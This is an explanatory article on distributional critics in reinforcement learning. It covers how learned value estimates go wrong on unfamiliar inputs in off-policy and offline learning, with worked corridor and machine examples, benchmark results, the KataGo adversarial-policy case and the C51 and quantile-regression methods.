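# Distributional critics and off-policy learning: keeping learned value estimates reliable on unfamiliar inputs

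## What a critic is and why it meets unfamiliar inputs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from numerical rewards rather than from being told the right action. Many reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a learned function that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, or from a particular action in that situation. The program then shifts its behaviour towards whatever the critic rates highly. This works well where training data are plentiful, but where data are scarce the critic still outputs a number, with no indication that it is a guess. A distributional critic, which predicts the whole spread of possible outcomes instead of their average, has the same weakness.

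### A corridor with three cells

In a simple example, a robot moves through a corridor of three cells, labelled s1, s2 and s3 from top to bottom. The robot is the agent, and the cell it occupies is the state. It has two actions, up and down. Going down from s3 takes it to a charger, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going up from s1 takes it out of the corridor and also ends the episode. Every move except the one to the charger gives a reward of 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, works through the same example without the robot and charger.

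The return is the sum of future rewards, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in s1 and goes straight down gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability distribution over actions for each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the policy "always go down", Q(s3, down) is 1, Q(s2, down) is 0.9 and Q(s1, down) is 0.81. Going up from s3 takes the robot to s2, where its expected return is 0.9, so Q(s3, up) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

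A critic estimates these numbers from experience. For the corridor, a table with six entries is enough. A robot that steers by camera almost never receives the same image twice, so its critic has to be a function that generalises from one input to similar ones, in practice a neural network. Some methods pair the critic with a second network, the actor, which represents the policy. Q-learning, the best-known method without an actor, takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

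### The one-step target

One way to train a critic is to wait until the episode ends and fit the return that the agent in fact obtained. Most of the methods that matter here update after every single step instead, moving Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the policy under evaluation would take there. The second term is the critic's own prediction. Training a critic towards a target that contains its own prediction is called bootstrapping. In Q-learning a′ is the action with the highest estimate, so the target becomes r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′. When the episode ends at s′ the second term drops out.

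In the corridor, every entry starts at 0 and each update replaces the old value completely. In the first episode, the robot eventually steps down from s3, and Q(s3, down) becomes 1. In the second, it steps from s2 to s3, and Q(s2, down) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, Q(s1, down) becomes 0.81. Information about the charger moves back one cell per episode, and each cell's value depends on the estimate for the next.

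Neural critics usually also need a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past transitions, each a tuple (s, a, r, s′), and training draws random batches from it. This lets each transition serve many updates and keeps batches from consisting of near-identical neighbouring moments. The target network is a frozen copy of the critic that supplies the Q(s′, a′) term. Without it, every update to the critic would also move the target the critic is trained to match. The training program either copies the critic's current weights into the target network from time to time or blends them in slowly; *Reinforcement Learning* gives a blend that keeps about 99.9 per cent of the old copy at each step. Both devices make training steadier, but they add no information about actions that nobody has tried.

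### Whose data the critic learns from

An on-policy method learns about the policy that is gathering the data. In off-policy learning, a behaviour policy gathers the data, and the critic learns to predict returns for a different policy, called the target policy. Q-learning is off-policy because it can compute r + γ max Q(s′, a′) from a recorded transition, whichever policy chose the action.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of off-policy learning. In the classic kind, the agent keeps acting during training and fills its buffer with transitions from its own successive policies. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a dataset collected once and doesn't act in the environment until training has finished. One of their examples is medicine, where a half-trained policy can't be allowed to treat patients, so the data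 have to come from physicians' recorded decisions.

The distinction matters when a method is called "off-policy". Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that deep Q-learning systems usually fill their buffers with data collected by slightly randomised versions of the current policy, so the data stay closely correlated with the policy under evaluation. Success under those conditions is weak evidence that the algorithm will work on data collected by an unrelated policy.

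An action is supported in a given state if the behaviour policy takes it there with more than zero probability. The same action can be supported in one state and unsupported in another. For example, a drug that physicians often prescribe is unsupported for patients with kidney failure if no physician gives it to them. A supported action may still be missing from the dataset. If the behaviour policy picks an action one time in a thousand and the dataset contains a hundred visits to the state, there is a 90 per cent chance that the action never appears. With continuous states, no state recurs exactly, so counting visits makes little sense, and learning depends in practice on whether the dataset contains examples that are close enough.

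An offline learner could avoid unsupported actions by copying the behaviour policy, but then it would do no better than the physicians. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering counterfactual queries about what would have happened under a different course of action from the one recorded. They call the resulting mismatch between training data and use "distributional shift", a term unrelated to distributional critics.

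### What "out-of-distribution" covers

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a state, or a state-action pair, that appears rarely or never in the training data. The term covers problems that arise at different times and for different reasons, and fixing one may not fix another.

Some OOD inputs arise inside the training target. Suppose the corridor data come from an operator who always drove the robot down from s3, so the pair (s3, up) is unsupported. In a table, its entry would stay at the initial value, but a neural network fills it in by extrapolation. Suppose the network's estimate is 2, although no return in this corridor can exceed 1. The Q-learning target for (s2, down) is then 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice the correct value. The maximum in the target selects the faulty value, so the error enters the estimate for a familiar pair even though the robot has never moved up from s3, and later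 updates can spread it further. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error and note that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough data near the queried pair. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) locates the main difficulty of offline learning in the same term of the target.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that every next state s′ in a training target comes from the dataset, so during training the critic evaluates unfamiliar actions but not unfamiliar states. Unfamiliar states arise in deployment, when the finished policy drifts away from the states the behaviour policy usually visited.

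A simpler problem shows how much harm this wandering can do. Levine and colleagues describe a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues about a policy trained to copy actions that are known to be optimal. Let ε be the policy's error rate on states like those in its training data, and H the number of steps in an episode. Setting aside a constant, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes per episode grows as H²ε. If the learner can also collect correct labels on the states its own policy visits, the guarantee improves to Hε. For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the first expression gives 100 mistakes, one for every step, and the second gives 1. The difference arises because mistakes compound. One mistake leads to a state outside the training data, where the 1 per cent error rate no longer holds, and more mistakes follow. The theorem covers only copying with perfect labels, but a policy that relies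 on a critic also visits unfamiliar states, and it has no such labels.

A similar problem arises when an agent trained offline continues learning online. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) compared the state-action pairs in an offline dataset with those the trained agent then visited, and found a clear difference. According to the paper, Q-values are inaccurate for the unfamiliar pairs, and updates based on them can destroy a good initial policy. The paper predicts that this shift will be worst when the dataset is narrow, for instance when a single policy generated it, and notes that the shift is also large when the agent is much better than the behavior in its data.

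The hardest states for a critic are those that an optimiser or an opponent finds because the critic errs there. A policy trained to maximise Q-values drifts towards actions with wrongly high Q-values, because training favours high Q-values whether or not they are accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues saw this when they trained a standard actor-critic method solely on expert data, a million transitions from an expert controlling a simulated one-legged hopper. The method soon settled on actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In a competitive game, an opponent can also find a position that the critic overrates and repeatedly steer play into it.

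A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a critic will be reliable when a search uses its estimates. Suppose a critic grossly overestimates one state in a thousand. A test on randomly drawn states will show an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and deployment in a neutral environment may look much the same, because those states turn up only as often as the environment produces them. But if a search picks the state with the highest estimated value from 1,000 candidates, and errors fall independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one candidate is grossly overestimated. When there is one, the search will tend to pick it because of the error.

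Online learning partly corrects overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that an overestimate draws the agent to a region where it collects real rewards, which then correct the estimate; the error may even help exploration. With a fixed dataset, this correction can't happen because the agent collects no new data.

### Chance and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the predictor lacks data (epistemic uncertainty). More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates both with the task of predicting how far a car on a highway travels in a given time. If the records omit speed, the distances vary in a way that more records of the same kind cannot explain, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the records include speed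 but cover only a handful of cars, the predictor is still unsure how speed affects distance. This uncertainty is epistemic because data from more cars would resolve it. The boundary between the two kinds therefore depends on what the data record, not on the physics of cars.

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes measures of aleatoric risk and epistemic uncertainty in predicted returns and proves that the two add up to the total variance. That variance is entirely epistemic with no data and entirely aleatoric with infinite data.

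A distributional critic learns to represent the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued for modelling the distribution of the return rather than only its expectation, as is common. Suppose cell s2 has a wet patch, so that going down reaches s3 nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot falls and the episode ends with no reward. For a robot that always goes down, the return from s2 is now 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. An ordinary critic should learn the mean, 0.81. A distributional critic should learn both outcomes and their probabilities, and more trips would not narrow that spread.

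The same distributional critic also returns a distribution for (s3, up), which the operator's data never contained. The shape of this distribution is extrapolated, just as the single number was. It could be a narrow peak at 2, which would mean that the critic predicts little randomness in the return. The narrowness doesn't indicate how much data supports the prediction.

The term "value distribution" has two meanings. Bellemare and colleagues used it for what some later authors prefer to call the "return distribution", because a value is already an average over random outcomes. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) also uses the later term. In its second meaning, "value distribution" describes uncertainty about what that average is. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it this way, for the spread in a policy's expected return that comes from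 not knowing how the environment works.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a lemma showing that treating a return distribution as if it expressed lack of knowledge can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. The lemma concerns Thompson sampling, an exploration rule that draws one plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Say one action always returns 1.1 and another returns 0 or 2 with equal chance. An agent that draws from the return distributions will choose the gamble half the time, however much data it has, even though the gamble's average return is only 1. An agent that drew from a distribution expressing its uncertainty about the two averages would stop favouring the gamble as evidence came in.

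The return distribution is still useful, but an estimate of it needs its own error bars. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the chance variation that the distribution describes from the statistical uncertainty about the distribution that comes from limited data. Measuring this statistical uncertainty requires something beyond the estimated distribution, such as the disagreement among several separately trained critics.

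### "Distributional" and "distributionally robust"

Distributionally robust learning is different from distributional critics, despite the similar name. A distributional critic estimates the range of returns that chance can produce in a single environment, and how likely each is, whereas a distributionally robust method considers many possible environments and estimates the expected return in the worst of them.

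Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, give a typical formulation. Start from a nominal model p⁰, the best available account of how likely each next state is. Admit every model p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from p⁰, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is at most δ. Leaving out a bonus that their method pays for varied behaviour, the target becomes

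y = E[r] + γ min E_p[Q(s′, a′)]

with the minimum taken over all the admitted models. In the corridor, the nominal chance of a fall in s2 is 0.1. A radius δ of about 0.15 admits chances of up to 0.3. The robust value of going down from s2 is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, where an ordinary critic gives 0.81 and a distributional critic gives the pair of outcomes 0.9 and 0 with their probabilities.

Cui and colleagues report average rewards up to 9.8 times those of the non-robust baseline in perturbed test environments, across five continuous tasks. This is evidence that the method protects against an environment that has changed since the data were gathered, but weaker evidence that it protects against actions missing from the data. The method considers the worst case over a set of models near p⁰, and in the offline setting Cui and colleagues have to estimate p⁰ with a generative model fitted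 to the dataset. Where the dataset has no examples, p⁰ is also a guess.

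## How a critic becomes confidently wrong

The maximum over actions in the Q-learning target favors actions whose values the critic overestimates, and bootstrapping then carries those overestimates to states where the data are good. The errors would do limited harm if they fell evenly above and below the true values and stayed in the states where they arose.

### Why the maximum favours high errors

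Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is 13 three times out of four, and 7 only when both are low, so the maximum averages 11.5. With ten such actions, the maximum is 13 in all but about one case in a thousand. A continuous action, such as a motor's torque, has infinitely many possible values to maximize over.

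Fujimoto and colleagues likewise argue that extrapolation error need not make a network's value estimates for unfamiliar actions too high on average, but maximising over noisy estimates produces a persistent overestimate. In an actor-critic method, the actor does the maximising, and the critic's estimate for the action it chooses enters the critic's next target.

### How bootstrapping carries the error back

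Suppose a robot learns to run a machine from the records of operators who tried several moderate speeds. Within that range, faster was better, and the best speed earned a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, running at that speed forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Nobody tried full speed, which soon jams the machine and is worth only 2. The critic network extends the trend and estimates that full speed is worth 18.

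Now consider a recorded step that earns 1 and leads to a state where the critic compares the two speeds. The target for that step is

y = 1 + 0.9 × max(10, 18) = 17.2

where 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 is right. The target for the step before it then contains 17.2 in place of 10, so it comes to 1 + 0.9 × 17.2 = 16.48, and again 10 is right. The last column below gives the return that the robot would collect if it followed the critic and chose full speed.

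| Steps before the choice of speed | Critic's value | Correct value | Return collected by following the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 17.2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16.48 | 10 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 12.79 | 10 | 7.21 |

The excess over the correct value is multiplied by γ at each step back. It halves about every 7 steps here, but with γ = 0.99, which Fujimoto and colleagues used in their experiments, it halves about every 69 steps.

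The error of +16 adds 7.2 to the target, but an equally large error in the other direction would not change it. If the critic rated full speed at −14 instead of its true value of 2, the maximum would be 10 and the target would be correct.

The steps in the lower rows of the table may be among the best documented in the dataset. Their recorded rewards are accurate, and more records of them would not reduce the error, which comes from the bootstrapped term. The error doesn't show up in the training loss either, because the loss measures the distance between the critic's output and the target. A critic that outputs the target value of 17.2 has a loss of zero.

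The error fades along a chain of states, but it can grow in a loop. Suppose the machine's state barely changes between steps, so that the network's estimates for the two speeds rise together, with the estimate for full speed always 20 per cent above the estimate for the recorded speed. Each round of updates then replaces Q, the estimate for the recorded speed, with 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 × Q, or 1 + 1.08Q. Starting from the correct value of 10, Q passes 1,000 after 50 rounds. A target network slows the rounds but does not remove the loop. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise warn that feeding extrapolated estimates back into the updates could make the estimates grow without bound.

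Values stored in a table can't escalate this way, because updating one entry doesn't change the others, but they can still be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a different environment. In that environment, the probability of each outcome is its frequency in the data, and an untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table entry, so an untried action whose entry starts at 18 stays at 18.

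The proof also shows that the critic can be wrong about actions that are in the data. If a move fails one time in ten, a dataset with ten attempts has a 35 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case the critic will learn that the move is safe. Training a neural critic also weights each error by how often the state-action pair occurs in the dataset, so the fit may be poor on the pairs that the new policy visits most often. Reweighting the data towards the new policy helps only if the dataset contains those pairs.

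### What new data can correct

If the robot keeps learning while it works, it will soon try full speed, because the critic rates that action highest. The machine jams, and the replay buffer records it. Once training has pushed the estimate for full speed below 10, the maximum selects the recorded speed again and the target one step back returns to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The next round corrects the estimate for the step before that. Bootstrapping carries the correction backwards just as it carried the error, but the machine has to jam first.

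A fixed dataset never gains a record of the jam, so the target stays at 17.2 however long training lasts.

### Learning from another agent's records

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic method, on a simulated one-legged hopper. In each experiment, one DDPG agent gathered data and another, starting from random weights, learned from that data without acting. To check the learner's value estimates, they drew 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the learner's current policy from each to the end of the episode, and added up the discounted rewards.

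Learning can fail even on a diverse dataset. The researchers built one by training an agent for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions and keeping every transition. The learner did significantly worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable. This suggests that the earlier failure on expert data was not due solely to the narrowness of that dataset, which seldom shows the results of bad actions.

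In another experiment, the two agents trained at the same time for a million steps, with the same algorithm and the same growing buffer, but only one chose the actions that filled the buffer. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the active agent's stayed stable.

This is the closest the paper comes to a controlled test of whether new data corrects a critic's errors. Both critics trained on the same rewards, but only the active agent acted on its overestimates and so collected data that could correct them. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a difference in the states the two initial policies would visit is enough to produce the gap.

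Data from another policy do not always cause failure. DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 steps collected by a policy that acted at random. These tasks are small enough for a random policy to cover most of the possible states and actions. The hopper's space of states and actions is larger, and even a million transitions leave parts of it uncovered.

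### The same failure in Atari games

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on nine Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of joystick moves. The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural version of Q-learning, online for 10 million steps. This partly trained agent then gathered 10 million new transitions per game. In about four-fifths of the episodes it chose a random move 20 per cent of the time, and in the rest it almost always played the move it estimated to be best.

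Three general-purpose algorithms then learned from each dataset: DQN, a distributional version called QR-DQN that predicts 50 quantiles of the return for each action, and REM, which trains on random mixtures of 200 value estimates. All three did poorly, although they made four times as many training updates as the online agent. QR-DQN was clearly the best of the three, but it generally scored below the behaviour policy, even with that policy's random moves included. Predicting a distribution helped but didn't solve the problem. QR-DQN's targets still contain a maximum over next actions and the network's own predictions, so a distribution wrongly centred on 18 shifts the target just as a single wrong estimate of 18 does.

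Across the algorithms in the benchmark, including methods designed for fixed datasets, drops in score coincided with diverging value estimates. The estimates of one of these methods, KL-Control, diverged downwards, so a diverging critic does not always overestimate. An algorithm that considers only actions similar to recorded ones scored best in every game.

These results seem to conflict with earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that ordinary algorithms learned well from fixed Atari data and that distributional ones did particularly well. Their dataset contained all 50 million transitions that a DQN agent collected during training, as its policy kept changing. The 2019 benchmark used one policy and a fifth as much data. A company that logs a single deployed system has data more like the benchmark's.

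In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) write that deep reinforcement learning "remains vulnerable to overestimation bias", and they trace it to the same pairing of maximisation and bootstrapping. They added a penalty to the targets of two widely used actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC. The penalty grows with the disagreement among several critics. On six simulated control tasks, with new data collected throughout training, average return rose by 18.5 per cent for TD3 and 18.8 per cent for SAC at the best of four penalty strengths.

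TD3 already limits overestimation by taking the lower of two critics' estimates, so the gain suggests that this safeguard can be improved even online. The evidence is indirect, though, because a penalty can also raise returns by stabilizing training. Choosing the best of four settings also inflates the result.

### A Go program certain of victory

The clearest case of a confidently wrong critic comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Its network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning and so serves as the critic.

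In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The attacker plays like a novice and loses to human amateurs.

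The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a group of stones that forms a closed loop, and then surrounding that group. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker began surrounding the group at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to do it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

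The value head typically gave KataGo a better than 99 per cent chance of winning for most of the game. Then the prediction reversed, often one move before the capture, when KataGo usually could no longer win. In 25 sampled losses at a modest search setting, KataGo's last chance to win came on average about 6 moves before the capture. In 25 losses at ten million search steps per move, it came about 8 moves before.

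KataGo's search looks ahead along many lines of play and averages the value head's predictions for the positions it reaches. This helps when the search gets far enough to find the capture. In ten positions from games KataGo lost to an earlier version of the attacker, raising the search from 1,600 to 500,000 steps led it to a winning move in eight. But if the value head misjudges most of the positions along the way, the average will be wrong too. The full attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps. In five positions from other lost games, KataGo chose a losing move even after a billion steps.

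This error has a different origin from the one in the machine example. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's original training run, in which the value head learned from the final results of games. The search's own estimate was the target only in a small share of positions, where the program branched off to try an alternative move, so bootstrapping can't be the main cause. Wang and colleagues report that Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that Go programs struggle to judge looped groups, which are normally very rare.

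Unlike the offline learners, KataGo also had a constant supply of new games. Wu even added unusual openings and random alternative moves so that the network would train on positions that good players never reach. It still didn't learn to judge the loops. A plausible reason is that both sides in self-play used the same network. New data correct a critic only in the situations that the players bring about, and if neither side knew how to exploit a loop, the games would seldom have shown that a loop could be fatal.

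### What the activations showed

To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) on pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete loop. In the other, they broke the loop by moving a stone or changing the colour of one or two stones, without altering the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

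At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, each a map of the whole board, differed strongly between the positions. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the attacked network with a later version trained on looped positions. As a check, they changed a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and those channels showed nothing unusual.

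The channels clearly respond to loops, but this doesn't establish that they cause the bad evaluation. The later version's activations began to diverge from the attacked network's well before layer 26, especially around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore say the channels may not be the root cause, and suggest investigating them further or trying targeted changes to them.

### A win probability is already a distribution

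If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, with no discounting, the return in a game of Go has only two possible values. A win probability of 0.99 then specifies the whole distribution, because the remaining 0.01 must be the probability of a loss. A distributional critic would add no information, so KataGo's mistake can't be explained by its critic predicting a single number. A win probability of 0.99 means that a win is nearly certain, but the critic can output it whether it has seen thousands of similar positions or none.

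The value head in the design Wu describes is distributional. It assigns probabilities to a win, a loss and no result, which can occur under some rules when play repeats in a long cycle. It also assigns a probability to each of 842 possible final score differences.

That finer distribution did not protect KataGo from an earlier attack by Wang and colleagues, which tricked it, when playing without search, into ending the game too soon. KataGo passed when it appeared far ahead, and the attacker passed as well, ending the game. Under the scoring rules used, KataGo's largest area earned no points because it still contained a few enemy stones. KataGo won 1.2 per cent of a sample of 250 games. After its last move in each game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. The predicted margin at that point was a win by 134.5 points on average, one move before KataGo lost by an average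 of 86.

The attacker's network had the same design as KataGo's but was trained on games of this kind. It estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, when the true figure was 98.8 per cent. Its typical error on the final score was under 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo.

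## Training a critic to predict the distribution of returns

KataGo's value head could learn a distribution of scores directly, because every finished game supplied a real score. A critic that bootstraps has only one reward and its own prediction for the next state, so its target is a distribution built from another predicted distribution. The distributional Bellman equation describes how to build it:

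Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, and its mean is the Q-value. The symbol =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same distribution, so this return is distributed like the reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action. The randomness comes from the reward R, the next state S′ and action A′, and the return that follows them.

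Suppose the return from the next state is 0 or 10 with equal chance, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. The return from the current state is then 1 or 10 with equal chance. An ordinary critic's target would be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is the correct mean, although no episode produces that return.

### When repeated updates converge

Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates with this equation converge to the true return distributions from any starting guess. Their proof measures error with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest version is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. If one return is always 0 and another is always 10, their distributions are 10 apart. An update that multiplies both returns by 0.9 and adds the same reward leaves them 9 apart. In the same way, each update multiplies the largest distance between the estimated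 and true distributions, over all state-action pairs, by at most γ.

Total variation distance compares the probabilities of outcomes and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. By this measure, the two returns are completely different both before and after the update, so it doesn't show any progress.

The theorem assumes exact updates to every state-action pair, so it doesn't cover actions missing from the data, such as full speed in the machine example.

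The guarantee also weakens when the policy is greedy, always taking the action with the highest estimated mean. The mean still converges to its optimal value at the usual rate, but the distribution may not converge. Bellemare and colleagues show why with a small example. Suppose a state offers a choice between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance. The gamble's mean is slightly higher, at 0.01. If the critic's estimates for both of the gamble's outcomes are 0.02 too low, the estimated mean is −0.01 and the greedy policy takes the guaranteed 0. Without discounting, the target for the preceding state is also a guaranteed 0, when the correct distribution is 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance. The error in the mean is only 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance has grown from 0.02 to 1 in a single update.

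If two actions have exactly the same expected return but different return distributions, some tie-breaking rules make the target alternate between the two distributions forever. In general, the estimates are only guaranteed to approach the set of distributions that some sequence of optimal policies could produce, possibly with a different policy at each step. The spread predicted by a critic trained this way can therefore change abruptly while the predicted mean hardly changes.

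### Fixed values: the categorical method

A neural network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so the builder must choose a restricted form. C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues proposed, uses 51 fixed, evenly spaced values called atoms. For each action, the network outputs one number per atom, and a softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. An action's Q-value is the probability-weighted average of the atoms.

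To build a target from a recorded transition, C51 takes the next action with the highest mean and replaces each atom z with r + γz. The shifted values rarely coincide with the original atoms, so C51 splits the probability of each one between its two neighbours, with the nearer atom getting the larger share. This step is the projection. If Δ is the gap between atoms, the lower neighbour of a value y receives the fraction

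(upper atom − y) / Δ

and the upper neighbour receives the rest.

In the example, the atoms are at 0, 5 and 10. The return of 1 lies one-fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four-fifths of its probability goes to the atom at 0.

| Outcome before projection | Its probability | Share to 0 | Share to 5 | Share to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
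| Projected distribution | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The mean is 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, as before.

The splitting rule began as a heuristic, but *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that it gives the best fit as measured by the Cramér distance, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions. In the example, the probability of a return at or below a given value is 0 for values below 1 and 0.5 for values from 1 up to 5. The average of this probability between 0 and 5 is 0.4, which is also the probability that the projection puts on the lowest atom.

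*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) showed that the projection can break the Wasserstein proof, then used the Cramér distance to prove that the tabular versions of the method converge. The limit isn't quite the true return distribution, but adding atoms brings it as close as desired (*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, 2024).

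The last step moves the network's probabilities p towards the projected probabilities p̂ by reducing the cross-entropy loss,

−Σ p̂ log p

summed over the atoms. A network that gives each of the three atoms a probability of one-third has a loss of 1.10. The minimum, at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, is 0.94, so the loss stays well above zero even when the prediction matches the target.

Minimising the Wasserstein distance itself gives wrong answers when the critic learns from single samples. On the corridor's wet patch, for example, the robot gets through nine times in ten. Suppose a success counts as 1, a fall counts as 0, and the critic predicts a success with probability μ. The distance between prediction and outcome is 1 − μ after a success and μ after a fall, which averages 0.9 − 0.8μ. That average is lowest at μ = 1, so the critic would learn to predict that the robot never falls. Dabney, Rowland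 and colleagues (2017) discuss the general form of this problem in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, and its average here is lowest at the correct value, μ = 0.9.

### Spread that the projection adds

The projection preserves the mean but widens the distribution. In the example, the variance rises from 20.25 to 22.25. The projection spreads even a guaranteed return of 1 across two values, with a probability of 0.8 on 0 and 0.2 on 5.

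Every update repeats the projection, so the extra spread builds up. One projection adds at most Δ²/4 to the variance, while discounting multiplies the existing variance by γ². C51's 51 atoms run from −10 to 10, spaced Δ = 0.4 apart. With γ = 0.99, the predicted standard deviation of a return with no randomness could be as high as about 1.4.

Bellemare and colleagues found that C51's predicted distributions for Atari games were often close to bell curves, even though the games are deterministic. They attribute this to the repeated discretisation. A wide C51 prediction is therefore weak evidence that the environment is random.

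### Setting the value range

C51 moves any target return above the highest atom down to that atom, and any below the lowest atom up to that one. If the reward in the example were 5 instead of 1, the possible returns would be 5 and 14. The projection would move 14 down to 10, lowering the mean from 9.5 to 7.5. More training won't remove this error, because it is part of the target.

The range depends on both the reward scale and γ. If rewards never exceed 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 may therefore require a range ten times as wide or rewards one-tenth as large. With the same number of atoms, the wider range makes the gaps between atoms ten times as wide, and one projection can add a hundred times as much variance. Bellemare and colleagues chose a range of ±10 after preliminary experiments on five games. In those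 games, too few atoms could lead to poor play, and performance kept improving as the number of atoms increased to 51.

A limited range protects against runaway estimates. A critic whose highest atom is 10 can't value full speed at 18, and the feedback loop that took an estimate past 1,000 would stop at 10. But the critic could still value full speed at nearly 10 when it is worth 2. It would then hardly distinguish full speed from the best recorded speed, and the robot might still jam the machine, because the cap limits the size of the error without correcting the ranking of actions. The cap alone doesn't explain C51's performance either, since Bellemare and colleagues report that similar clipping made an ordinary DQN significantly worse in most games.

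### Fixed probabilities: quantile regression

QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead assigns each of N values a fixed probability of 1/N and trains the network to predict the values. The designer doesn't have to choose a range for the values in advance, and the targets r + γz don't need to be projected onto fixed atoms.

Each value estimates the quantile at the midpoint of its share of the distribution. With two values, the shares are the lower and upper halves, so the values estimate the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles. These midpoints give the smallest Wasserstein error for a given number of equally likely values.

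An asymmetric loss moves each value to its quantile. Let τ be the quantile level, and u the sampled target minus the estimate. The loss is

τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

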